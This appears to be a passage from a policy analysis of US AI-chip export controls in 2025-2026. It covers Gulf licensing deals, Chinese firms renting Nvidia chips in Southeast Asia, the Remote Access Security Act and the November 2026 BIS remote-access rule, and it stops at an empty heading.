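Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described an 18-month gap in enforcement and cited a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed whether there had been a gap. Eighteen months is too long on any count. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, only sixteen and a half months before the guidance, and the doubt lasted about a year because it began with the May 2025 announcement.

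The officials seem to have the stronger legal argument. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026, it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. That presumption would make little sense if those companies did not need licences. But an exporter who relied on the press release had some excuse, and BIS took a year to correct the misunderstanding.

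The guidance also allowed "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise followed the EAR to keep using, storing and servicing chips already in place until further notice. BIS reminded exporters how to report their own violations, which implies that it thought some sales had been illegal. In practice, a Chinese subsidiary that had filled a data hall in Malaysia during that year could keep the machines but not buy more.

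### From the May 2025 agreements to the first licences

The Gulf states wanted far more chips than the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed. During Trump's tour in May 2025, the UAE announced a joint AI campus with the United States in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is at the centre of the campus. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi-backed company G42 is developing the cluster with several US companies, including Nvidia, which will supply GB300s. Saudi Arabia set up an AI company, Humain, under its Public Investment Fund.

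The May agreements committed the US government to allow exports in principle, but didn't license any. Both countries remained in Country Group D:4, so suppliers still had to apply for licenses.

US operators received licences first. Microsoft had already obtained some under the Biden administration, and by its own account used them to build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips (the H100's predecessor) in the UAE. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. If Microsoft measures equivalence by peak performance, the new licences covered about 19,000 H100-equivalents. American operators were easier for US officials to approve because officials could hold their head offices responsible for what happened in Abu Dhabi.

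G42 and Humain waited until 19 November 2025 for the Commerce Department to authorise exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to each. A shipment of that size has the computing power of about 87,500 H100s, well above the basic national cap in the AI Diffusion Rule, and needs a site with roughly 94 megawatts of power. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 100 megawatts in each country.

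Both companies were also authorised to buy far fewer chips than they wanted. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year. Humain had announced on the morning of the approval that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its authorisation covered about 6 percent of that number. Just Security attributes the slow progress to disputes inside the US government. The Commerce Department reportedly wanted the UAE to make its promised investments in the United States before it approved sales, while members of Congress repeated warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's relationship with China.

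### Security and reporting conditions

US law keeps licence applications and their terms confidential, so the exact conditions for G42 and Humain are not public. The Commerce Department described them as "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

Its later agreement with Qatar gives a better idea of what they involve. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department says that the terms resemble those of earlier deals in the region and include:

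- physical access, meaning who can enter the data halls and handle the chips
- remote access, meaning who can log in and use the chips over a network
- "Know Your Customer" checks, in which the operator establishes who its customers are before it serves them

BIS is to monitor compliance continuously. The remote access condition mattered most for China policy because, until November 2026, no general US rule clearly stopped a foreign data center from renting chips to a Chinese company. A licence condition could do so for a particular site. The Gulf therefore had a control that Malaysia lacked, because chips for the Gulf needed licences.

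How well the conditions worked is harder to judge, because they depend largely on reports from the operator and the Commerce Department has not published any.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

In July 2026, BIS gave up most of this control for a short list of recipients. Its rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), in force since 10 July, moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group of close partners.

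Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted only certain recipients:

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, but the exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
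| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, though BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and all other companies | Yes |

The exemption applies only if the company that receives the chips and every end user are on the list. If an unlisted Dubai bank wants its own GB300s, its supplier still needs a licence. The bank can also ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

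Just Security says the Emirati government and G42 now have "near-unfettered access" and could buy millions of chips. That is fair for purchases made before April 2027, but it omits that the access expires then and that everyone else needs a licence. Under the rule, G42 and Core42 are supposed to become US companies by that date, and if they don't, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

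G42 could gain more from moving its headquarters to the United States than from its place on the list. In November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement for five other hub countries but excluded US-headquartered companies that meet reporting rules. If G42 really moved its headquarters, it could presumably use that exclusion for data centers in Malaysia or Indonesia as well.

G42's status is still narrower than that of its American partners. According to *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, G42 and Core42 cannot use Strategic Trade Authorization. This exception lets exporters send many other sensitive goods to close partners without a licence. The eight US companies can use it, for instance to import thermal cameras that guard a data center.

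Just Security's more serious complaint is that the July rule removed the limits on Chinese customers. Those limits were conditions in export licences, so they do not apply to shipments that need no licence. This was a real gap at the time. The rule stated that being on the list does not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR, but part 744 then contained no specific control on remote access. BIS added one in November. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter that knows G42 will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies has needed a licence to send it chips, whether or not G42 is on the list.

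So the gap lasted about four months. The protection is still weaker than before because BIS no longer reviews each large order or writes security terms into it, and has to find out what G42 is doing by other means.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia got no such upgrade and is still in D:4, so Humain's suppliers and American companies that want to build there need licences. Elon Musk's xAI can import chips into the UAE freely but needs a licence for the 500-megawatt data center it has announced with Humain.

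The November 2026 agreement with Qatar follows the older model of quotas and conditions. The US Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, of which 100,000 are for QAI, the state AI company, and 200,000 are for data centers that US companies operate in Qatar. If all were as fast as GB300s, they would amount to 750,000 H100-equivalents and need about 800 megawatts.

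Two thirds of Qatar's quota is for American operators. The AI Diffusion Rule also made growth easier for companies based in the United States or allied countries than for local ones, though by different means. But Qatar, with about three million people, can receive fifteen times what the rule's basic cap would have given it, in just over two years instead of three.

### Deliveries and construction in late 2026

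Authorised chips and delivered chips are very different numbers in the Gulf.

| Recipient | What it sought or announced | What the US has authorised | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | A "first batch" of undisclosed size before July 2026 |
| Humain | 600,000 chips over three years | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Some Blackwell chips in December 2025 |
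| QAI | – | Up to 100,000 chips through 2028 | – |
| US operators in Qatar | – | Up to 200,000 chips through 2028 | – |

In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller programme of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. Hancock reports that the first phase was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale installation from mid-2027. Of the 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are divided in proportion to the power, about 16,000 of the 27,000 will serve that customer. Saudi Arabia's national AI company would then largely be providing data-centre space and cloud services to an American company.

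Just Security also reports signs of weaker demand in the region for the most powerful chips. Even before the war with Iran, Saudi officials had begun to talk more about applying AI than about training new models, and many recent Gulf deals involve applications, such as G42's work on banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander. The late US licences may therefore not fully explain the slow build-up, since it isn't clear that Humain could have used 600,000 chips if it had received them.

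Stargate UAE is further along. Just Security reports that satellite images show construction continuing despite the war. The first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave that date in late October. It is not confirmed whether the first phase has started.

The July rule probably made a large difference to the project. On the same power figures as for the 94-megawatt site, the 200-megawatt first phase could run about 74,000 GB300s, so G42's original authorisation would have filled less than half of it. The full gigawatt would need about 371,000, more than ten times the authorisation. OpenAI and Oracle might have obtained licences of their own, but since July neither they nor G42 has needed any.

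### Confirmed war damage

Amazon has confirmed the damage to its Gulf data centers in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that, according to Amazon's cloud division, drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery.

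Amazon is the only owner to have confirmed a hit on its sites, though an Iranian military video threatened Stargate UAE. The March attacks showed that licence conditions on guards, locks and log-ins, which protect chips against theft and misuse, do not protect them against drones. Amazon's buildings held ordinary cloud services, and a campus with several hundred thousand AI chips would be a more valuable target.

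Just Security adds that the war could also slow the Gulf down in less visible ways. Air strikes have disrupted ports, building materials cost more, and the UAE depends on foreign specialists who can leave. By one estimate, only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workforce was educated in the country, compared with more than 90 percent in Israel.

### Do the agreements bind the Gulf to US technology?

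Supporters of the agreements argue that the Gulf states have the money and energy to build AI data centers with or without American approval. If they build with Nvidia chips, they will need American replacements every few years, along with American software and support. That dependence should give Washington influence over who uses the data centers, and it keeps out Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The partners also invest in the United States. In its July rule, BIS put the UAE's direct investment there at more than $1 trillion and described the UAE as a regional leader in export controls that works closely with the BIS officer stationed in the country.

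The argument's weak point is its assumption that the Gulf would otherwise turn to China, which has few AI chips to spare for export. If the UAE had no real alternative to Nvidia, it would have bought American chips on much stricter terms, and Washington didn't need to drop the licence requirement to keep Huawei out. Supporters can reply that China's output will grow and that a partner who feels badly treated will still remember it in 2030. That is a reasonable argument for selling chips to the Gulf, but a weaker one for removing the conditions.

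Just Security argues that the United States got little in return for the July rule. The UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties to China or Russia, apart from the promise about G42's ownership. Just Security acknowledges that US officials may have wanted to reward an ally in the war with Iran. It also reports that, before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had set up with the family of his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approvals, but it has made the agreements easier to attack in Congress.

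Gulf investors have also put money into projects outside the deals. MGX has invested in a data center near Paris whose main customer is the French AI developer Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal. These investments give the Gulf some options outside the American and Chinese industries, but they are small compared with a 5-gigawatt campus that will run on American chips. The supporters therefore seem to be right about hardware, at least for this decade.

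### Leakage and ties to China

Critics worry about three kinds of leakage, and the agreements address some better than others. The first is physical diversion. BIS acknowledges that illicit buyers could try to exploit the UAE's busy ports and airports. But the companies on the July list are large and easy to inspect, and 35,000 chips on a single guarded campus should be harder to divert than the same number spread across dozens of small resellers.

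Remote use by Chinese companies is harder to detect. G42 has reportedly had ties to Huawei, and Just Security suggests that this may explain the State Department's caution about transferring technology to the UAE. The November 2026 rule now restricts remote use, but it works only if G42 checks its customers properly and BIS can tell when it hasn't. An American majority owner would help because US officials could demand records from it directly.

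The remaining worry is the theft of model weights. If OpenAI runs its best models in Abu Dhabi, it has to store copies of the weights there. A spy who copied them would get the product of a training run without needing any chips. Just Security argues that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf to prevent such theft. Export rules offer less protection than they might have, because BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights when it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

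### Strategic computing power abroad

The November 2025 authorisations for G42 and Humain together cover 175,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.4 percent of the very roughly 40 million that existed worldwide in late 2026. Qatar's quota comes to less than 2 percent. These amounts are so far much smaller than suggested by Just Security's argument that the July rule gave away control over computing power, which it calls one of the most valuable geopolitical assets the United States will have in the coming years.

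The objection is more convincing if the Gulf builds what it has announced. Five gigawatts of GB300s in Abu Dhabi would equal about 4.6 million H100s, nearly 12 percent of today's world total. The share would be lower when the campus was finished, because the total is growing fast, but by then US companies could depend on Abu Dhabi for capacity they couldn't quickly replace. The Emirati government could delay a permit or a power connection to get its way on other issues. Supporters count the Gulf's dependence on the United States but leave out this US dependence on the Gulf.

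Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same terms as the UAE, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners already plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030.

Congress may push the other way. Hancock reports that leading members of both parties wanted to add chip controls to the annual defence bill in November 2026, though the executive branch still issues the licences. The administration has until 6 April 2027 to decide whether to let G42's exemption lapse. Until then, US officials can threaten to do so, which gives them back much of the bargaining power they gave up in July.

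## Renting restricted chips from abroad

Most hubs outside the Gulf received their chips without a licence, and so without any condition against renting them to Chinese companies. Until November 2026, US law therefore let a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips rent thousands of them in Indonesia, Malaysia or Japan. One estimate from December 2026 implies that Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents outside the United States, about half the computing power of all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025.

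### Why a rental was not an export

US export rules apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands, and a cloud customer receives none of these. None of the licence tests that BIS was then enforcing depended on who would later use the chips remotely.

Rentals inside the United States are lawful for a different reason. Noah Tan explains that a sale by Nvidia to a company in Texas is not an export, even if that company is the subsidiary of a foreign group. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese company's subsidiary can therefore own Blackwell chips in Texas, but the headquarters test bars it from importing the same chips into Johor.

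The rental had to be genuine. If the servers later went on to China, that was smuggling, whatever the rental contract said.

### From the server order to the finished model

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. Nvidia sells many of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so INF Tech was probably using 32 full racks, which hold 2,304 chips.

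An operator that rents out restricted chips orders servers from a supplier, which checks the chip, the country and the buyer. In 2025 an Indonesian buyer with no Chinese parent company passed these checks. The operator then has to find about 6 megawatts of power for the racks and their cooling. It may well have signed up its customer before ordering the servers, as Aolani Cloud seems to have done with ByteDance in Malaysia.

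Once the racks are running, the operator gives the customer's engineers accounts. The engineers upload their data and a training program from Shanghai. The program divides the data among the chips, and each chip calculates how the model's weights, the numbers it stores, should change. The chips combine their results over the network, update the model and start on the next batch, repeating this many thousands of times. At the end, the engineers download the weights. A model with 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

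The chips are still in Indonesia, but the company now has a finished model that it can run at home on whatever chips it owns. Answering one question takes far less computing than training the model, so weaker chips are often good enough. McFaul and Bresnick note in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that DeepSeek and Alibaba have both committed to using more domestic chips for inference. A developer can rent the best chips for the months when it needs them most and use Chinese ones afterwards.

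### The known contracts

| Customer | Operator | Chips | H100-equivalents | Known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | A data center in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | – |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | About 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | $1.2 billion contract, December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | 90,000 | Over $2.5 billion of hardware |
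| Alibaba | Speedmatrix, in a YTL data center in Malaysia | – | – | – |

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-east Asia, according to Noah Tan. Tan also counts at least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

Tencent's contract works out at $80,000 per chip. Aolani's servers cost about $69,000 per chip, so at that price a contract of five to seven years, the usual length in South-east Asia, would barely cover the machines and their electricity. Tencent's contract is probably shorter. Over three years, the price would be about $3 per chip per hour, well below the $10 starting price in the Carnegie model of data center finances. Large customers get discounts, and this is only one contract, but it does not suggest that Tencent paid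 a high premium because it could not buy the chips itself.

In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. In November, researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such signs can show which chip a developer used, but not whether the developer rented it lawfully in Malaysia or ran a smuggled one in China.

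### How much computing power China rents

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates China's compute by adding the chips inside China to the chips that Chinese companies can use remotely. Researchers have a fairly good idea of the first number but not the second, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Remote use is harder to track because, unlike a chip shipment across a border, it leaves no customs record, and most rental contracts are private.

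In an estimate published in December 2026, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative founded by Konstantin Pilz, identified six ways China gets AI computing power. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes four of them: legal imports, smuggling, renting inside the United States, and renting outside it. Chinese-made chips are presumably a fifth.

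The Center estimates that about 13 percent of China's remote access comes from data centers in the United States, and that ByteDance accounts for most of it. It expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

If ByteDance's 60,000 chips were the whole 13 percent US share, China would be renting about 460,000 Blackwells worldwide, some 400,000 of them outside the United States. The true totals would be somewhat higher, because ByteDance accounts for most of the US share but not all of it. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the 400,000 chips equal about a million H100s. If none of them were in Europe, that would be around a fifth of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents outside the United States, China and Europe. The three contracts in the table with known chip counts add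 up to 53,300 chips, about an eighth of the 400,000, and ByteDance's 36,000 were only planned.

The 13 percent US share is very uncertain. If foreign rentals stay at 400,000 chips, the share would be about 2 percent if ByteDance rents only 10,000 chips in the United States and a third if it rents 200,000. Some of the US rentals may also be unrelated to Chinese AI development, because ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's US business, which needs its own computing power.

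SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind *No Red Flags*, forecasts that Chinese investment in the use of US data centers will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026, Rogelberg reports. At Aolani's price, $20 billion would buy servers with about 290,000 chips, or about 230,000 if a fifth of the money went to buildings and power equipment. Either figure is above the top of the Center's range for ByteDance. SemiAnalysis may be counting commitments for data centers that aren't running yet. If it isn't, renting in the United States is much larger than the Center's central estimate.

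The firm also expects Chinese hyperscalers to double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029. That is about 26 percent a year, while the world's AI computing capacity is multiplying by 2.6 each year. If the forecast is in megawatts, the usual unit for data center leases, computing power would grow faster than 26 percent a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Leasing would also have to recover from an abrupt stop. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

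### Licensed, Chinese and smuggled chips

| Source of computing power | Rough size in H100-equivalents | Main drawback for the Chinese user |
|---|---|---|
| Renting outside the United States | 1 million, end of 2026, implied by the Center's figures | The operator can end access; US restrictions since November 2026 |
| Renting inside the United States | 150,000 for ByteDance, with a range of 25,000 to 500,000 | Exposure to US intelligence agencies |
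| Licensed H200s | Up to about 750,000 approved by May 2026 | A cap on each buyer, an older chip and Beijing's reluctance |
| Huawei's chips | 155,000–400,000 made in 2026 | Weaker and scarce |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 through 2025, Epoch AI's median | Illegal, with an uncertain supply |

The H200 is the best Nvidia chip a Chinese company can lawfully import. It has the same peak performance as the H100 and more memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, interprets the January 2026 move to case-by-case review as a willingness to accept managed access instead of strict exclusion.

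By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Reuters reported then, in *US clears chip sales to 10 China firms as Nvidia eyes breakthrough*, that Nvidia had not delivered any because Beijing feared that imports would weaken its own chip industry. Rogelberg wrote in December that China had "settled for" H20s and H200s, so some have probably arrived since.

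Renting had no such cap. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia alone would have more computing power than the 75,000 H200s the company could import. It would also use newer chips, and a rental contract could later include Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Renting would also avoid Chinese customs, where Beijing can most easily hold up a shipment. Chinese officials could still tell ByteDance not to rent, but that would take a separate decision.

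Chinese chips are not yet available in such quantities. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith put US production for the year at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. Feith was arguing for tighter controls, but even his higher figure for Huawei's annual output is less than half of what Chinese companies appear to rent abroad. Chinese developers had also been slow to train on domestic hardware. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had used Chinese chips. That count is now old, and companies such as Zhipu reportedly train on Huawei chips.

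Unlike a renter, the owner of a smuggled chip can use it for years without an operator's permission. But renting was easier for a large company to plan around. A buyer of smuggled servers can't be sure when the next batch will arrive, whereas ByteDance could contract for a whole cluster at once. Now that the November rule is in force, the remaining lawful choices for large-scale work are H200s, Chinese chips and data centers in the United States.

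### The Remote Access Security Act

The new BIS rule does not cover the American data centers because using them involves no export, and Congress would have to pass a law to cover them. The House passed a first Remote Access Security Act in 2024 as part of a package of bills on China, but it stalled in the Senate. A revised version passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. As of early December 2026, the Senate had not passed it. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

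The Act would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access. Noah Tan explains that BIS could then require cloud providers to check that their customers and end users are either unrestricted or licensed, and could seek civil and criminal penalties against providers in the United States or abroad. The Act would not itself ban any rental, and a future administration could leave the power unused or threaten to use it in negotiations with Beijing.

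BIS would also have to decide whom and what to restrict. Tan points out that a rule aimed only at Chinese customers depends on identifying them, which is hard because a customer can use a shell company, disguise its location or spread one training run over several data centers. A ban on all foreign customers would be easier to enforce, but American cloud providers would lose a great deal of business. Tan suggests starting by checking whether customers are on the Entity List or affiliated with companies that are, and auditing renters that exceed a certain amount of computing power. BIS would examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train a frontier model, so Chinese companies could keep using American clouds for video streaming and storage.

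American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, reviews the Act alongside the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. It doubts that export controls work well over the long term, citing smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies and costs to US companies. The Act addresses none of these problems, but it would stop Chinese companies from shifting their rentals from Malaysia to Texas, a move Tan considers likely if restrictions cover only foreign data centers.

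### Consistency with the chip controls

The simplest argument for restricting rentals is that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use over the internet. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls.

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He said remote access was "a feature" of the previous policy, not a loophole. Rogelberg, who reports the exchange, adds that the Commerce Department under both Biden and Trump let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips on American soil. Huang may well be right that officials allowed rentals on purpose. But if renting chips is largely the same as possessing them, the old policy denied Chinese companies very little, which was its critics'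 complaint.

Huang's description is accurate enough for training a model but fits other uses less well. Noah Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site. An owner can also keep a chip for its whole working life, while a renter can lose access if the operator ends the contract. The case for not restricting rentals depends largely on this last difference, so Huang's testimony doesn't support it.

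### Military use

McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. In one, from July 2024, an army unit asked to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour, so a machine with 10,000 cores would finish the work in about six weeks. The unit may not have cared where the chips were, and a supplier in China could have used A100s bought before the controls began.

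Requests for physical chips are more common in the documents, and the quantities can be tiny. In May 2025 a military laboratory wanted sixteen H100s, enough to fill two servers, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. A control designed to catch frontier training runs would be unlikely to detect a rental of that size.

Commercial models seem a bigger concern. The same documents include requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, analyze flight paths and compare images. Others wanted to use it to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles, or in a cyber training range with functions for "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick believe companies, not the Chinese government, build the country's most capable models. If so, slowing Alibaba's next training run in Malaysia also delays the models the army can get from Alibaba.

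Huang has argued that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. Many of the documents require domestic technology, which gives his argument some support, and McFaul and Bresnick can't tell how many US chips the military uses. But his argument only covers the military's own hardware. An officer who runs DeepSeek on a Huawei server still benefits if DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips.

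### Monitoring, revenue and the power to cut off

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for letting Chinese developers rent chips outside China. American companies earn the profits, and the US can monitor what the developers are doing and cut off their access almost instantly. American start-ups also build on the open models and software that Chinese developers publish.

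Monitoring and quickly cutting off customers are both much easier when the operator is American. But the Center estimates that about 87 percent of China's remote access is outside the United States. Much of it is presumably through operators like Aolani, and cutting off a customer there can take months.

Nvidia earns money from its chips wherever they end up, but the rent goes to the operator, so American cloud companies gain only from customers they serve themselves. Supporters of controls also worry that cheap access to American chips helps Chinese developers take customers from the American companies that have spent billions on training models. Nvidia responds that renters get used to American technology and stay with it.

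These arguments favour steering Chinese customers towards American clouds over leaving the whole market open. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes this as one of two possible directions for US policy, in which President Trump would let Chinese companies rent only through US hyperscalers. Washington would then have the visibility that Patel and colleagues describe, but would give up most of the limit on Chinese computing power. Chinese companies might also refuse, if Tan is right that they rent abroad to stay out of reach of US intelligence.

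### Leverage, retaliation and Chinese chips

Opponents of controls have also argued that a threat to cut off rentals is useful in a crisis, but that the United States can carry it out only once, after which Chinese companies will put more effort into doing without American chips. Noah Tan, who made this argument in May 2026, added that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is true of INF Tech, but it is less reassuring about ByteDance, whose planned Malaysian cluster is sixteen times larger.

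BIS has since carried out most of the threat by restricting rentals from foreign data centers. The threat now applies only to the American part of the market, which the Act would cover. The opposite argument is that closing the rental market should make licences to buy H200s more useful in bargaining, because they were worth little to Beijing while Chinese companies could rent Blackwells freely.

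China can retaliate against US export controls. When the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, partly in response and partly because of US tariffs. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs, so it could restrict exports again.

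The effect of the controls would depend heavily on China's own chip industry. Rhodium Group estimates the future ratio of US computing power to the computing power Chinese firms can use, whether in China or abroad. Its strict scenario combines enforcement against remote access and smuggling with an end to H200 licences.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
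|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US hyperscalers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the gap between US and Chinese computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. If US computing power is the same in both cases, then without strict enforcement, rentals, smuggling and H200s would together supply about half of Chinese firms' computing power that year. The estimate combines all three, so restricting rentals alone would widen the gap by less.

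For any given rate of Chinese chip production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030. Opponents say, however, that the controls themselves speed up Chinese production. If they are entirely right, strict enforcement leads to fast Chinese growth and the looser policy to slow growth, and the gap in 2030 is fivefold either way. Under strict enforcement, the United States would have had a larger lead for a few years but lost the revenue. Assuming that opponents are entirely right is extreme, since Beijing was already pushing companies towards domestic chips while they could still rent abroad. A larger lead for a few years could also matter a great deal if AI systems soon take over much of the work of building their successors, which is why advocates want strict controls now.

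## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, the remote access rule has required suppliers to get a US licence before sending advanced chips to any data center outside the United States that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule doesn't forbid anyone to rent AI chips to a Chinese company.

This indirect method works around BIS's earlier opinions. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Wiley finds that the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely overturn it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of that research firm's findings, describes the rule as treating remote access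 as an export. This description is legally wrong, though the effect is similar, because the licence requirement applies when somebody ships or transfers a chip, or puts it to a new use.

In the same document, BIS also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to five hub countries, gives chip factories fewer ways to clear certain orders, and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the EAR.

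### The end-use control in § 744.24

The new control covers AI chips above the TPP limits, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately. As Morrison Foerster set out the test, a company needs a licence when:

- it exports, reexports or transfers a covered item within a foreign country
- it knows at the time that a data center will use the item to provide computing power to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country
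- that computing power exceeds 12 million TPP in total

Group D:5 has more than twenty members, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but China is the one with large AI developers looking to rent chips. The control applies to data centers anywhere that serve companies from these embargoed countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes it as applying to data centers in those countries.

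For a new shipment, the exporter normally applies for the licence. But an operator could order chips before it has signed any customers, and its supplier would then not know of any Chinese tenant. The rule therefore also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and a year later wants to rent them to a developer in Beijing, the operator must get a licence first. This applies even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

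"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in the EAR, so being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds that data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect ownership by people in the restricted countries. A plan like Aolani Cloud's, to buy about 25 times its existing hardware, should now make a supplier ask who the customer is.

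Under the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, a foreign-made product can fall outside US jurisdiction if controlled US parts make up a small enough share of its value. Section 744.24 also removes that exemption for covered US-origin items, so a covered American chip remains subject to the control even if an assembler in Taiwan builds it into a much more expensive foreign system.

Operators with several sites have to consider whether those sites are linked, because the threshold applies to linked data centers together. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, and lists the aggregation method among the main issues for public comment. It is not obvious, for example, whether two sites count as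 linked if they share a training job but don't replicate data.

### The threshold in chips and racks

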